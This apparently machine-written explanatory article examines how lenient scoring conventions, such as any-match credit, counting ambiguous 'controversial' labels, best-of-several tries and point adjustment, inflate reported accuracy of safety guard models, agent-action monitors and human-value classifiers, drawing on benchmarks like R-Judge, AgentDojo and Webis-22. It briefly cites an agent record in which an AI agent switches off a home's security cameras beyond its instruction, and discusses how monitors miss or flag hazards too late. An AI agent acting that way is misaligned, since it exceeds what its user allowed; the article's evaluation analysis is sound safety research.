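# How lenient scoring conventions inflate the reported accuracy of safety and value classifiers

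## How is a safety or value classifier scored?

A safety classifier is a program that reads a text, an image or a log of an AI system's actions and labels it harmful or harmless, or within or outside a policy. A value classifier labels a text with the human values it expresses, such as security or care for nature. AI developers use safety classifiers to block dangerous requests to chatbots and dangerous answers from them, online platforms use them to find illegal material, and researchers use value classifiers to label more news articles and manifestos than any team could read. Hardly any of these users check the labels one by one. They rely on a reported figure for how often the classifier is right.

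An evaluator runs the classifier on a set of test cases, compares each output with a reference label, usually from human annotators, and applies a rule that turns the comparisons into a score. This rule is the scoring convention, and the score depends on it as well as on the classifier. A convention is lenient if it gives the same outputs a higher score than a defensible stricter one would. Sometimes no score is published. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms looking for new child abuse images have depended on a few opaque classifiers, and that it was rare for a company to publish evaluation details, as OpenAI did for its own in November 2026.

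### Three classifiers and three kinds of task

Guard models, the most common safety classifiers for chatbots, screen what users type and what the chatbot answers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe and assigns a category of harm, such as violence. Its developers trained it partly on matched pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" (unsafe) and "How to make a cake" (safe), so that it would not learn to react to harmless words. New guard models keep appearing, such as Mistral AI's small, downloadable model, described in *Introducing Shieldstral*.

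Other classifiers assess the actions of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. An agent can do damage without writing anything offensive. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 records of agents at work. Each record holds the user's instruction and then, turn by turn, the agent's thought, its action and the feedback from its environment. In one, a user leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent also turns off the security cameras. A second language model reads each record, writes an analysis and ends with one word, "safe" or "unsafe".

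The third example is value detection. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, which annotators labeled for 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. For example, "We need to do more to protect the environment" is labeled "Universalism: nature". A sentence can express several values or none, and about half of these sentences express none.

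Classifying the agent records is a binary task, with two possible answers. Assigning Qwen3Guard's severity labels is a multi-class task, with three possible answers, of which exactly one applies. Value detection is multi-label, since any number of the 19 values may apply at once, and an evaluator has to decide whether a prediction must get the whole set right or earns credit for a single shared label. Evaluators also partly choose the task itself. Yeste and Rosso also asked a binary question about the same sentences, whether any value is present. On F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, a model of the same type scored about 0.73 on that question and around 0.3 on the 19 values. The easier question is legitimate, but a reader who sees only "F1 of 0.73 for detecting human values" will probably assume the score is for the harder one.

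### From verdicts to metrics

All the usual metrics treat the reference labels as correct, but those labels are produced in quite different ways. Trained annotators labelled and cross-checked the R-Judge records. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety classifiers on Chinese-language answers, using labels proposed by three language models. Human experts then inspected a sample, from 20% of the cases where the three models agreed to 80% of those where all three differed.

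The evaluator fills in a confusion matrix, a table that counts cases by reference label and classifier verdict. Safety researchers normally treat "unsafe" as the positive class. A harmful case is therefore a true positive (TP) if the classifier flags it and a false negative (FN) if the classifier clears it. A benign case is a false positive (FP) if flagged and a true negative (TN) if cleared.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 samples, 54.7% of them unsafe. In the confusion matrix for the middle-sized version of Qwen3Guard, 46.0% of all samples are true positives, 8.8% are false negatives, 20.9% are false positives and 24.4% are true negatives. The table below gives the metrics for this model and for the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma. The specificities are calculated from the other published figures.

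| Metric | Formula | Meaning | Qwen3Guard | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of harmful cases flagged | 84% | 45% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | share of benign cases cleared | 54% | 88% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flags that are right | 69% | 82% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | share of all verdicts that are right | 70% | 65% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 76% | 59% |
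| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | mean of the two rates | 69% | 67% |

Many papers give the false positive rate instead of specificity; it is one minus specificity.

Harsh and colleagues rank by recall, on the ground that missed harm is worse than a false alarm. That puts Qwen3Guard first of the 14, although four other models beat it on accuracy. The ranking rests on a judgement about costs, and a company whose chatbot blocked nearly half of all innocent prompts might judge differently. (It would probably not see a rate that bad in practice. All the benign samples in this benchmark come from a collection built to study toxic text, so many are likely to be borderline.)

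F1 is the headline figure on many safety benchmarks, including R-Judge. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so high precision cannot make up for very low recall. But the formula reduces to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which has no term for true negatives. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which reran R-Judge on newer models, therefore looked at specificity and balanced accuracy alongside the official F1. The original R-Judge results show why that helps. On records where an outsider had planted malicious instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 91.5% of the unsafe cases but cleared only 42% of the safe ones. On records of accidental harm, it flagged 72% of the unsafe cases and cleared 89% of the safe ones. The F1 scores, 72% and 81%, don't show that the model flagged too many safe cases in the first setting and missed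 more unsafe ones in the second.

In a multi-label task, each label has its own confusion matrix and F1 score, so the evaluator must also choose how to average across labels.

### Prevalence and the decision threshold

Prevalence is the share of cases that truly belong to a class. Recall and specificity each look at one class only, so a change in the mix of harmful and benign cases does not by itself move them. Accuracy depends on the mix directly:

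accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Precision also depends on how common positive cases are. If Qwen3Guard kept the recall and specificity in the table but were run on traffic in which one conversation in ten was harmful, its precision would drop from 69% to about 17%, because false alarms from the large benign majority would far outnumber the correct flags. Test sets seldom resemble real traffic in this respect. Just over half of the R-Judge records are unsafe. The frequent human values appear in 8–9% of sentences, and some of the rare ones in under 3%.

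Test-set builders can also change prevalence by moving the score cut-off above which a sample counts as unsafe. Most of the samples that Harsh and colleagues used came with automatic toxicity scores between 0 and 1, and the team first set the cut-off at 0.5. When they raised it to 0.7, the unsafe share of the whole benchmark fell from 54.7% to 24.4%. Qwen3Guard's verdicts stayed the same, but its precision fell from 69% to 34% and its recall rose from 84% to 92%.

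Many classifiers also have a cut-off, called the decision threshold, which is the level at which the probability they output becomes a "yes". Lowering it produces more flags, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. The usual threshold of 0.5 works badly for rare classes because classifiers seldom give them probabilities that high. Yeste and Rosso chose a better threshold on separate validation sentences and fixed it before scoring the test sentences. This raised the mean F1 over the 19 values from 0.282 to 0.315. None of the additional inputs they tried, such as neighbouring sentences or word lists, added more than 0.005 on average. A difference in score between two value detectors may therefore be mostly a difference in their thresholds.

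The threshold is part of the classifier because it changes the verdicts, but it also becomes part of the scoring when the evaluator chooses it after seeing the test results.

### The same outputs, counted differently

The way evaluators count Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", can greatly change its reported recall and ranking. Its developers meant the label for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or application. Most safety benchmarks have only two labels, so evaluators must count controversial cases as either safe or unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted them as unsafe. Had they counted them as safe, recall would have fallen from 84% to 47%, and the model would have dropped from first place to tenth. Accuracy would have fallen only slightly, from about 70% to about 68%.

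Yang and colleagues tried both options on their own data, and accuracy moved in the opposite direction. Counting the middle label as unsafe raised recall from 45% to 60% but lowered accuracy from 84% to 80%. On both benchmarks, this stricter reading catches more harmful cases and clears fewer benign ones, and the formula above explains why the effect on accuracy differs. More than half of the cases in the first benchmark are harmful, so the gain on harmful cases affects accuracy more. In the second, about a fifth are harmful, so the loss on benign cases affects it more. An evaluator who wanted the higher accuracy would have to treat the middle label as unsafe on the first benchmark and as safe on the second.

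The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results in a strict mode, which counts the label "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. Its headline average uses the better of the two results on each benchmark, as the report openly states. For the largest version of the model, this average F1 is 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts. Using either mode throughout would give about 86, which is below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival with only one setting. The practice is partly defensible because the benchmarks follow different policies, and an operator who knows its own policy could choose the matching mode in advance. But the choice of mode in the table depends on the test scores, which are not available to anyone running the model on unlabelled traffic.

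Lenient scoring is easy to confuse with two other faults. The first is a judge that approves too readily. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 AI models decide whether computer-using agents had completed their tasks, and found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. The verdicts themselves were wrong, and a strict scoring convention would expose the problem. The second fault is test data that the classifier has already seen in training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) measured 91.0% accuracy for Qwen3Guard on prompts from public datasets and 33.8% on 145 new ones. Young acknowledges that a change in the type of prompt could also explain the drop. Nearly all of the new prompts were harmful.

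### A thousand conversations

To isolate the effect of scoring, suppose a guard model screens 1,000 conversations, 100 harmful and 900 benign, whose reference labels are beyond dispute. The model flags some conversations, clears others, and gives no verdict on the rest because it abstains, refuses to answer, or returns output that the evaluator's software cannot read.

| | Flagged | Cleared | No verdict | Total |
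|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 51 | 9 | 40 | 100 |
| Benign | 42 | 798 | 60 | 900 |
| Total | 93 | 807 | 100 | 1,000 |

One missing verdict in ten is a high rate, but higher rates occur. Wang and colleagues left one model out of their R-Judge results because 21% of its output was unreadable.

This table has six cells rather than the confusion matrix's four, so the formulas do not yet apply. The model is right on 849 conversations (51 harmful and 798 benign) and wrong on 51 (9 misses and 42 false alarms). Its accuracy depends on how the evaluator treats the remaining 100, which have no verdict. Leaving them out makes it 849 out of 900. Counting each as an error makes it 849 out of 1,000. A third approach is to score them by what the chatbot would do with them in use. If it blocks everything that lacks a verdict, the 40 harmful conversations count as caught and the 60 benign ones as false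 alarms. If it lets them through, the 40 count as misses and the 60 as correctly cleared.

Recall shifts even more than accuracy because the missing verdicts are concentrated in the harmful conversations. The model caught 51 of 60 harmful conversations if missing verdicts are excluded, 51 of 100 if they count as misses, and 91 of 100 if blocking counts as catching.

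## What happens when one matching label is enough?

Each of the thousand conversations had one correct answer, harmful or benign. In a multi-label task, such as naming every harm in a message that threatens violence and also reveals someone's address, a classifier often gets only some of the labels right. The most generous way to score such an answer is any-match credit, which counts a prediction as correct if at least one predicted label is among the reference labels.

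### Five scores for one sentence

Suppose annotators using a scheme of 20 values label the sentence "Families here look after one another, keep up the old festivals and want safe streets" with benevolence, tradition and security. An evaluator could score a prediction against these three reference labels in at least five ways.

- Any-match credit gives full marks if the prediction and the reference labels share at least one label, and nothing otherwise.
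- Exact match gives full marks only if the two sets are identical.
- Hamming accuracy treats each of the 20 values as a separate yes-or-no question and gives the share answered correctly.
- Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared labels by the number of labels that appear in either set.
- Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all labels and all texts, then applies the usual F1 formula to the totals. The table applies it to this one sentence.

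| Prediction | Any-match | Exact match | Hamming | Jaccard | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition, security, conformity | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 67% |
| Tradition, power, achievement | 100% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 33% |
| All 20 values | 100% | 0% | 15% | 15% | 26% |
| No value | 0% | 0% | 85% | 0% | 0% |

Any-match credit gives the first three predictions the same score, although one has two values right out of three and another lists every value. Exact match also scores them equally, because it marks all three wrong. Hamming accuracy is lenient in a different way. The correct answer is "no" for 17 of the 20 values, so a program that never names a value scores 85%, more than one that correctly names tradition but adds two wrong values. Jaccard overlap and micro F1 penalise both missing and surplus labels, and they rank the first three predictions sensibly.

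Any-match credit also has no obvious way to score texts without reference labels, such as the half of Yeste and Rosso's sentences that express no value. If an evaluator excluded those sentences, the score would omit every false alarm the classifier raised on them.

### What guessing earns

Suppose a program ignores the text and picks k different labels at random from a list of L, and the text has g reference labels. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. The program has C(L, k) possible picks, and C(L − g, k) of them avoid every reference label. Its chance of a match is therefore

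any-match rate of guessing = 1 − C(L − g, k) / C(L, k)

A program guesses at random from 20 values, and each text has three reference labels. With three guesses, 680 of the 1,140 possible picks contain no reference label, so the program scores 40%. With five guesses, 6,188 of 15,504 picks miss, and it scores 60%. With 18 or more guesses, it always scores 100%, because only 17 of the values are wrong. Yet on average 15% of its guesses are right, however many it makes. Under exact match, three random guesses would succeed once in 1,140 texts.

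An any-match score of 60% is thus no better than chance for a classifier that names five values per sentence, but far better than chance for one that names a single value, where guessing would score 15%. Readers need the average number of predicted and reference labels to know which case applies. Even then, the formula for random guessing underestimates the score a program can get without reading the text, because some values are much more common than others and a program that always named the most common ones would usually beat random picks. A developer who tunes a classifier for any-match credit can also easily raise the score by letting it output labels that it rates as improbable.

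Under top-k credit, the classifier ranks all the labels, and the evaluator counts the case as correct if a reference label is among the first k. The classifier can no longer gain by naming more labels, because the evaluator fixes k, but the chance rate is the same as before: 60% for the top five of 20 labels when a case has three reference labels, and 25% when it has one. Top-k credit suits a tool that offers a human moderator five suggestions, but it is a poor measure of a system that acts on its first choice.

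### Right verdict, wrong category

In *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a language model labeled the items of three psychological questionnaires, where each item was designed to measure one moral concern or value. The model found the intended label every time, but it added one or two others on 4 of 30 items in one questionnaire, 12 of 42 in another, and 17 of 40 in the one based on Schwartz's values. Its any-match score is therefore 100% on all three questionnaires, while its exact-match scores on the same outputs, calculated from these counts, are 87%, 71% and 58%.

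Luck explains little of the 100% any-match score on the Schwartz questionnaire. The model gave each item 1.4 to 1.9 labels on average, and picking that many of the ten values at random would include the intended one 14% to 19% of the time. The model is good at finding the intended value, and the any-match score leaves out only its tendency to add others. Chen and colleagues interpret the extra labels as a sign that some items do touch on several values, in which case exact match is too strict.

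In safety work, evaluators often merge all harm categories into a single "unsafe" label. A guard model that labels a post encouraging self-harm as "violence" then gets full credit. *SafeVision* (2025) presents a classifier for harmful images and gives results by category. From these, one can calculate that the SafeVision model assigned 89% of harmful images to some harm category, right or wrong, but it recognised only 57% of hateful images as hate. For GPT-4o the figures are 93% and 65%. Merged scoring may explain only part of these gaps, since the models may have labelled some of the hateful images safe. The merged score is the relevant one for a filter that blocks every harmful image, but a platform that sends self-harm posts to a crisis team and threats to the police also needs the correct category.

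Some evaluators accept near matches. *Aegis2.0* (2025) groups related harm categories into themes, on the assumption that categories often overlap, and counts a prediction as correct if it falls in the same theme as the reference label. It reports category accuracy as high as 94%. *Opir* (2026) tested four safety classifiers on naming harm categories where several can apply, and the best averaged 54% accuracy over 17 datasets and subsets. The two evaluations also used different models, texts and lists of categories, so nobody can say how much of the 40-point difference is due to lenient scoring.

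Merging labels can raise or lower a score. *MUSE* (2026) compared the verdicts of WildGuard, an openly available guard model, with those of an automated judge that distinguished full from partial compliance with harmful requests. On 290 responses from longer conversations, the two agreed in 62% of cases when only full compliance counted as unsafe, and in 78% when partial compliance counted too. WildGuard tends to flag partial compliance, so the broader definition matched its verdicts more closely. On 1,175 responses to single requests, the broader definition lowered agreement slightly, from 98.3% to 97.3%.

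### One success in several tries

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators sometimes run each case several times and count it as solved if any run succeeds. If a model is right with probability p on each of n independent tries, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and every time with probability pⁿ. A model that is right 70% of the time would score 99% on four tries if one correct answer is enough, and 24% if all four must be correct.

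Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this gap for 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. The lenient rule also hid nearly all the differences between models. Among 12 models plotted in the paper, lenient scores ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The team chose its questions partly because some model had failed on them, so the gaps may be wider than on an ordinary test.

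Scores also rise when a model is asked the same question in several wordings and has to answer only one correctly. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the median model scored 70.6% on the standard wording of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. It scored 87.2% if a correct answer to any wording counted and 46.1% if it had to be right on all of them. MMLU questions have four options, so a program that guessed at random, separately for each of four wordings, would be right at least once in 68% of cases.

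Both studies tested general questions, so the size of the gap could be quite different for safety classifiers. But the strict rule better matches how people attack a guard model. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can reword the request until one version gets past the guard, so the guard has to be right on every version. Any-try credit makes more sense where something can check the attempts and pick out the good one, as a proof checker does in mathematics.

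### One flagged step in a long record

Records of AI agents can run to dozens of steps, and evaluators usually want one verdict per record. They often treat the whole record as flagged if the classifier flags any step. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *DreamGuard* to compare guards that inspect each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. If the guard intervenes at least once before the record ends, an unsafe record counts as caught and a safe record counts as a false alarm. Their "safety rate" is the share of unsafe records caught, which is recall for whole records.

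Small error rates add up quickly under this rule. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags nothing in a harmless 50-step record is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. It therefore raises a false alarm on about 39% of such records, and on 87% of harmless records with 200 steps. To keep false alarms to 1% of harmless 50-step records, the guard could wrongly flag only about one step in 5,000.

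Real errors are seldom independent. The steps of a record share a context, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same records and affect fewer of them than the formula predicts. Lin and colleagues avoided assuming independence by setting their guard's threshold on whole records. They took the highest risk score from each safe record in a set and chose a threshold that only a target share of those scores would exceed. The method worked well on new records from the same benchmark, SafetyDrift, where the guard flagged 3.7% of safe records. With the same threshold, it flagged 29.4% of safe records on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools.

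Stray flags also raise the safety rate. A program that flagged 1% of steps at random would flag at least one step in 39% of unsafe 50-step records, and each of those records would count as caught. A safety rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. On SafetyDrift, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of unsafe records but also flagged 78% of safe ones, so the 41% is not evidence of even a weak ability to detect unsafe records.

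Whether a flag at the wrong step deserves credit depends on how the flag is used. If a human reviewer reads every flagged record afterwards, a flag at any step will bring the incident to light. But if the guard is supposed to stop an agent from leaking a file, a flag after the leak is useless. Lin and colleagues therefore measured how often a guard's first flag came strictly before the first hazardous step. For Llama Guard 4 on AgentDojo, this happened in 0.6% of unsafe records, against a safety rate of 67.4%. The gap is less damning than it looks, because the timing measure excludes flags at the hazardous step itself. Those flags still come in time, since the guard inspects an action before the agent carries it out. The two figures do not show how many of the remaining flags were late.

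Giving credit for early flags creates a problem of its own, as one of the team's experiments shows. They tested versions of their guard with parts removed, on a benchmark called ASSE-Security:

| Version | Unsafe records caught | Safe records flagged | First flag before the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGuard | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| Without the first training stage | 100.0% | 92.0% | 63.0% |

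The impaired version appears much better at predicting danger because it flags nearly every record, safe or not, and therefore often flags early.

A stricter evaluator could require a flag at the exact hazardous step, but this would penalise guards for some of the disagreement between people about which step that is. On the three benchmarks without their own step labels, two annotators chose the same first hazardous step in 80% to 88% of records, and steps at most one apart in 90% to 95%. Allowing a difference of one step removes about half of this disagreement, and a flag at the other end of the record still earns no credit.

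### Point adjustment, a warning from machine monitoring

Engineers who monitor machines had already encountered a version of this problem in time-series anomaly detection, where a program reads sensor data and flags moments when something seems wrong. The reference labels mark whole stretches of time as anomalous, often hundreds of moments long. From 2018, many researchers used a convention called point adjustment, in which flagging a single moment in an anomalous stretch counts as detecting every moment in it. They reasoned that one alert during a fault is enough for an operator to act. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises the recall of one set of predictions from 0.20 to 0.79 and its F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

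*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed how misleading point adjustment can be. It turns false negatives into true positives and leaves false positives alone, so it can never lower F1. It also gives very high scores to random flags. A program that flags each moment with a probability of 1% has a less than 1% chance of missing an anomaly that lasts 500 moments. If it flags even one of them, it is credited with 500 true positives, whereas a false alarm elsewhere counts as only one false positive. The rule for agent records is less lenient in this respect, because a single false alarm turns a whole safe record into an error.

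The team compared random scores with seven published methods on five standard datasets. On data from a small-scale water treatment plant, the random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969, while the best published method reached 0.935. Without adjustment, the random scores reached only 0.216, and the published methods scored between 0.55 and 0.81. Random scores beat all seven methods on four of the five datasets. The exception had relatively few anomalies, and they were short, so random scores were less likely to hit them by chance. On the water treatment data, the methods' ranking with adjustment also bore almost no relation to their ranking without it.

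Kim and colleagues wanted to keep partial credit, since the labels are rough and some moments inside an "anomalous" stretch look normal. They proposed adjusting a stretch only if the program had flagged more than a chosen percentage of it. As that percentage rose, the random scores soon lost their advantage, while a trained model kept most of its score. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes other compromises. One gives credit only if the program flags an anomaly within its first few moments. Another, the composite F-score, credits a stretch after a single hit but calculates precision moment by moment, so scattered false alarms still count in full.

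These repairs work if researchers run a detector once and report the result. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested 11 replacement metrics by checking how often a random detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score. A single random run did so on at most 11% of the 250 data series under every metric. Lyu then reported only the best of several random runs, which is any-try credit applied to the whole experiment. Under affiliation-F1, a metric that gives credit for flags near an anomaly, the best of three random runs reached the 90% threshold on a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 reached it on 98%. Scores on metrics based on precision and recall barely changed, because a random detector's precision stays close to the share of moments that are anomalous. Lyu recommends that researchers report single runs or disclose how many they tried.

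### Requiring every label to be right

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) takes the opposite approach to any-match credit. The two models label a text according to a written content policy. In its internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%. The highest score was 52.2%, from an internal OpenAI classifier called Safety Reasoner.

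A model with a strict score of 46.3% can still be right about any given policy much more often than it is wrong. If errors on different policies were independent, an accuracy of about 86% on each of five policies would produce that score, and so would about 93% on each of ten. OpenAI does not say how many policies it included, and without the number of labels, a strict score can be as hard to interpret as a lenient one.

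The same report gives the larger model an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's public moderation dataset from 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot. These figures do not show how a more lenient rule would have changed the 46.3%, because the texts, the policies and the metric all differ. Comparisons between models have the same problem. The safeguard model leads the general-purpose model OpenAI built it from by 13.8 points on the strict test and by about 2.5 points on each public dataset. Exact match may have magnified a modest advantage, because small gains on each policy multiply, or the internal test may be closer to what OpenAI trained the model to do. Scoring the internal test policy by policy as well would show whether exact match magnified the advantage.

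## When is it fair to accept more than one label?

Exact match is fair only if each text has one right answer, and some texts do not. Suppose five annotators read the comment "Somebody should teach that referee a lesson." Three take it as ordinary grumbling and two as a threat. A majority vote makes "harmless" the reference label, so a classifier that labels the comment "threat" gets no credit, although two of the five annotators chose that label. If a test set contains many such comments, an exact-match score partly measures how well the classifier predicts the outcome of close votes.

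The argument for leniency covers only cases where people dispute whether a label applies at all, as they do with "threat" in the referee example. The more common these disputes are, the stronger the argument. It doesn't cover a sentence that expresses several values at once, like the one about families, festivals and safe streets, because a classifier that finds only some of those values has missed something.

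### How much people disagree about values

Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, had crowdworkers label the values behind short arguments, in a dataset now known as Webis-22. The annotators' agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

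Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and about 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, advised researchers to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.8, and none below about 0.67. Annotators with an alpha of 0.49 can still agree far more than half the time. If a value appears in 5% of arguments, two people who each assigned it to 5% of them at random would disagree on 9.5%, and an alpha of 0.49 corresponds to disagreement on just under 5%. In that case, most of the agreement is on arguments where the value is plainly absent.

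Disagreement of this size makes classifier scores hard to interpret. The best language model that Chen and colleagues tested on the American arguments in Webis-22 reached a macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the separate values, of only 0.44. Some of its errors are debatable. One argument says that homeschooling should be banned because it denies children life skills and contact with their peers. The annotators labeled it "tradition" and the model did not, but Chen and colleagues call the model's answer plausible. In another of their datasets, the model applied the label "liberty" to the statement "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships", but the annotators did not. This reference label looks like a mistake. Correcting it is better than accepting both answers, which would still reward a classifier that repeated the mistake. On one set of statements, two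 language models scored higher on "liberty" than human annotators did.

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) examined how much people disagree about the values expressed in social media posts. In the study, 1,079 people each rated 30 posts for the 19 Schwartz values. The 5,211 posts came from real users' feeds on X, and typically six people rated each one. Agreement between people was low, and agreement between people and a standard language model was even lower. Disagreement also varied by value within a single post. Everyone thought that "Not all disabilities are visible!" strongly expressed concern for equality and did not express tradition, but they were divided on whether it expressed humility.

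Garbled posts are an unlikely explanation, because the team had already used a language model to screen out the 37% of posts that were hardest to understand. But the survey design may have contributed. Raters first marked broad groups of values and were then shown specific values only from those groups, so someone who found no "conservation" in a post was never asked about tradition or security separately.

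Annotators can disagree because they are careless, so low agreement alone does not show that several answers are reasonable. Epstein and colleagues provide better evidence by predicting the disagreements. They trained a model on the ratings and adjusted it to each person using a few of that person's answers. Its predictions correlated with a person's ratings 66% more strongly than other people's ratings did, and 28% more strongly than the consensus did. Disagreement caused only by carelessness would not be predictable in this way. Some of what the model learned may be habits, such as marking many values in every post, rather than different readings of the text. The two percentages also imply that the consensus matched an individual about 30% better than another individual did, so a majority label is still informative, even on a task this subjective.

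### Forced choices and response sets

Majority votes usually rest on forced choices, in which each rater must pick exactly one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters instead for a response set, meaning all the labels they find reasonable. The paper is about "LLM judges", language models that replace human raters in labelling the output of other AI systems, for example as toxic or not toxic. Developers normally check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people's forced choices.

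Suppose ten people rate two comments, and those who find both labels reasonable pick "not toxic" when they have to choose.

| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who find only "toxic" reasonable | 3 | 3 |
| Raters who find only "not toxic" reasonable | 3 | 7 |
| Raters who find both reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Forced choices, toxic to not toxic | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| Response sets that include "toxic" | 70% | 30% |
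| Response sets that include "not toxic" | 70% | 70% |

The forced choices are identical, although far more people could see comment A as toxic. Suppose an LLM judge reads comment A exactly as the raters do but tends to pick "toxic" when it has to choose. It will disagree with the majority vote, and the evaluator will record an error even though the model and the raters differ only in how they settle a tie.

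Guerdan and colleagues describe the distortion with a simple model. Let θ be the shares of raters who would give each response set after careful thought, E the probabilities of slips such as overlooking a label, and F the probabilities of picking each label from a given response set. The forced choices that an evaluator sees are then

O = F × E × θ

In the table, no rater makes a mistake, and F assigns everyone who finds both labels reasonable to "not toxic". An evaluator who knows only O cannot recover θ, because two labels allow three possible response sets, and infinitely many mixtures of them produce the same 3 to 7 split. Collecting more forced choices would make the split more precise but would not show how many of the seven found both labels reasonable.

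The evaluator must also decide how to combine the ratings of each text. Hard aggregation keeps only the label with the most votes, which is "not toxic" for both comments. Soft aggregation keeps the proportions, 30% "toxic" and 70% "not toxic", but these still come from forced choices. With response sets, the evaluator can keep the share of raters who included each label, and the shares may add up to more than 100%. Alternatively, the evaluator can accept every label that enough raters included. With a cut-off of 50%, both labels are acceptable for comment A and only "not toxic" for comment B.

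To compare judges, the team prefers to keep the shares and calculate the squared difference between the judge's and the raters' shares, summed over the labels and averaged over all texts. A lower error is better. A judge that called both labels reasonable for every text would have an error of 0.18 on comment A and 0.58 on comment B, but it would get full marks on both under any-match credit. Response sets therefore allow for real disagreement without rewarding a judge for accepting everything.

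### Choosing a judge of toxicity

The first version of the study compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments. It evaluated them for two uses. Content filtering uses the judge's ratings to decide which texts to suppress, and is scored by decision consistency, the share of texts on which the judge and the human raters would make the same decision. Prevalence estimation uses the judge's ratings to estimate what share of texts is toxic, and is scored by the gap between that estimate and the one based on human ratings.

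Civil Comments contains only forced choices, so nobody knows the raters' response sets. Guerdan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with different assumed values of β, the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have found "toxic" reasonable. If a share p of raters chose "toxic", the share whose response sets include it is p + β(1 − p). To reach a 50% cut-off, a comment needs half its raters to choose "toxic" if β is zero, but only 29% if β is 0.3.

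Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest agreement with the majority vote at every value of β. It was also the best filter when β was zero, but Mistral Small was better when β was 0.3 or more. At 0.3, Sonnet's decision consistency was 34.5% lower than Mistral Small's, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 34%.

The estimated prevalence of toxicity was even more sensitive. Raising β from zero to 0.05 doubled the share of comments that counted as toxic. This change lowers the required vote only from 50% to about 47%, so many comments must have been just short of a majority. Statistical methods that correct a judge's prevalence estimate with a sample of human labels do not remove this problem if those labels are themselves forced choices.

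How much weight the 34% deserves depends on whether β is as high as 0.3 for human raters. The team could measure β for the models, by asking them for both forced choices and response sets, and found values from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.44 for Mistral Small. The two models whose ratings were closest to people's, Mistral Small and Sonnet, both had values above 0.3, which the team takes as a sign that 0.3 is plausible for people too. This is weak evidence, because models and people may agree on most comments and still label doubtful ones differently. The study shows convincingly that the choice of judge can depend on something evaluators do not normally measure, but not how often evaluators choose the wrong judge.

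The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that the usual approach selects judges that perform up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. Like the earlier 34%, this is a worst case, not an average. The notes to the team's software (posted under the name lguerdan, with the same title as the final paper) give an example in which OpenAI's o3-mini is the best judge but comes fourth when scored against forced choices.

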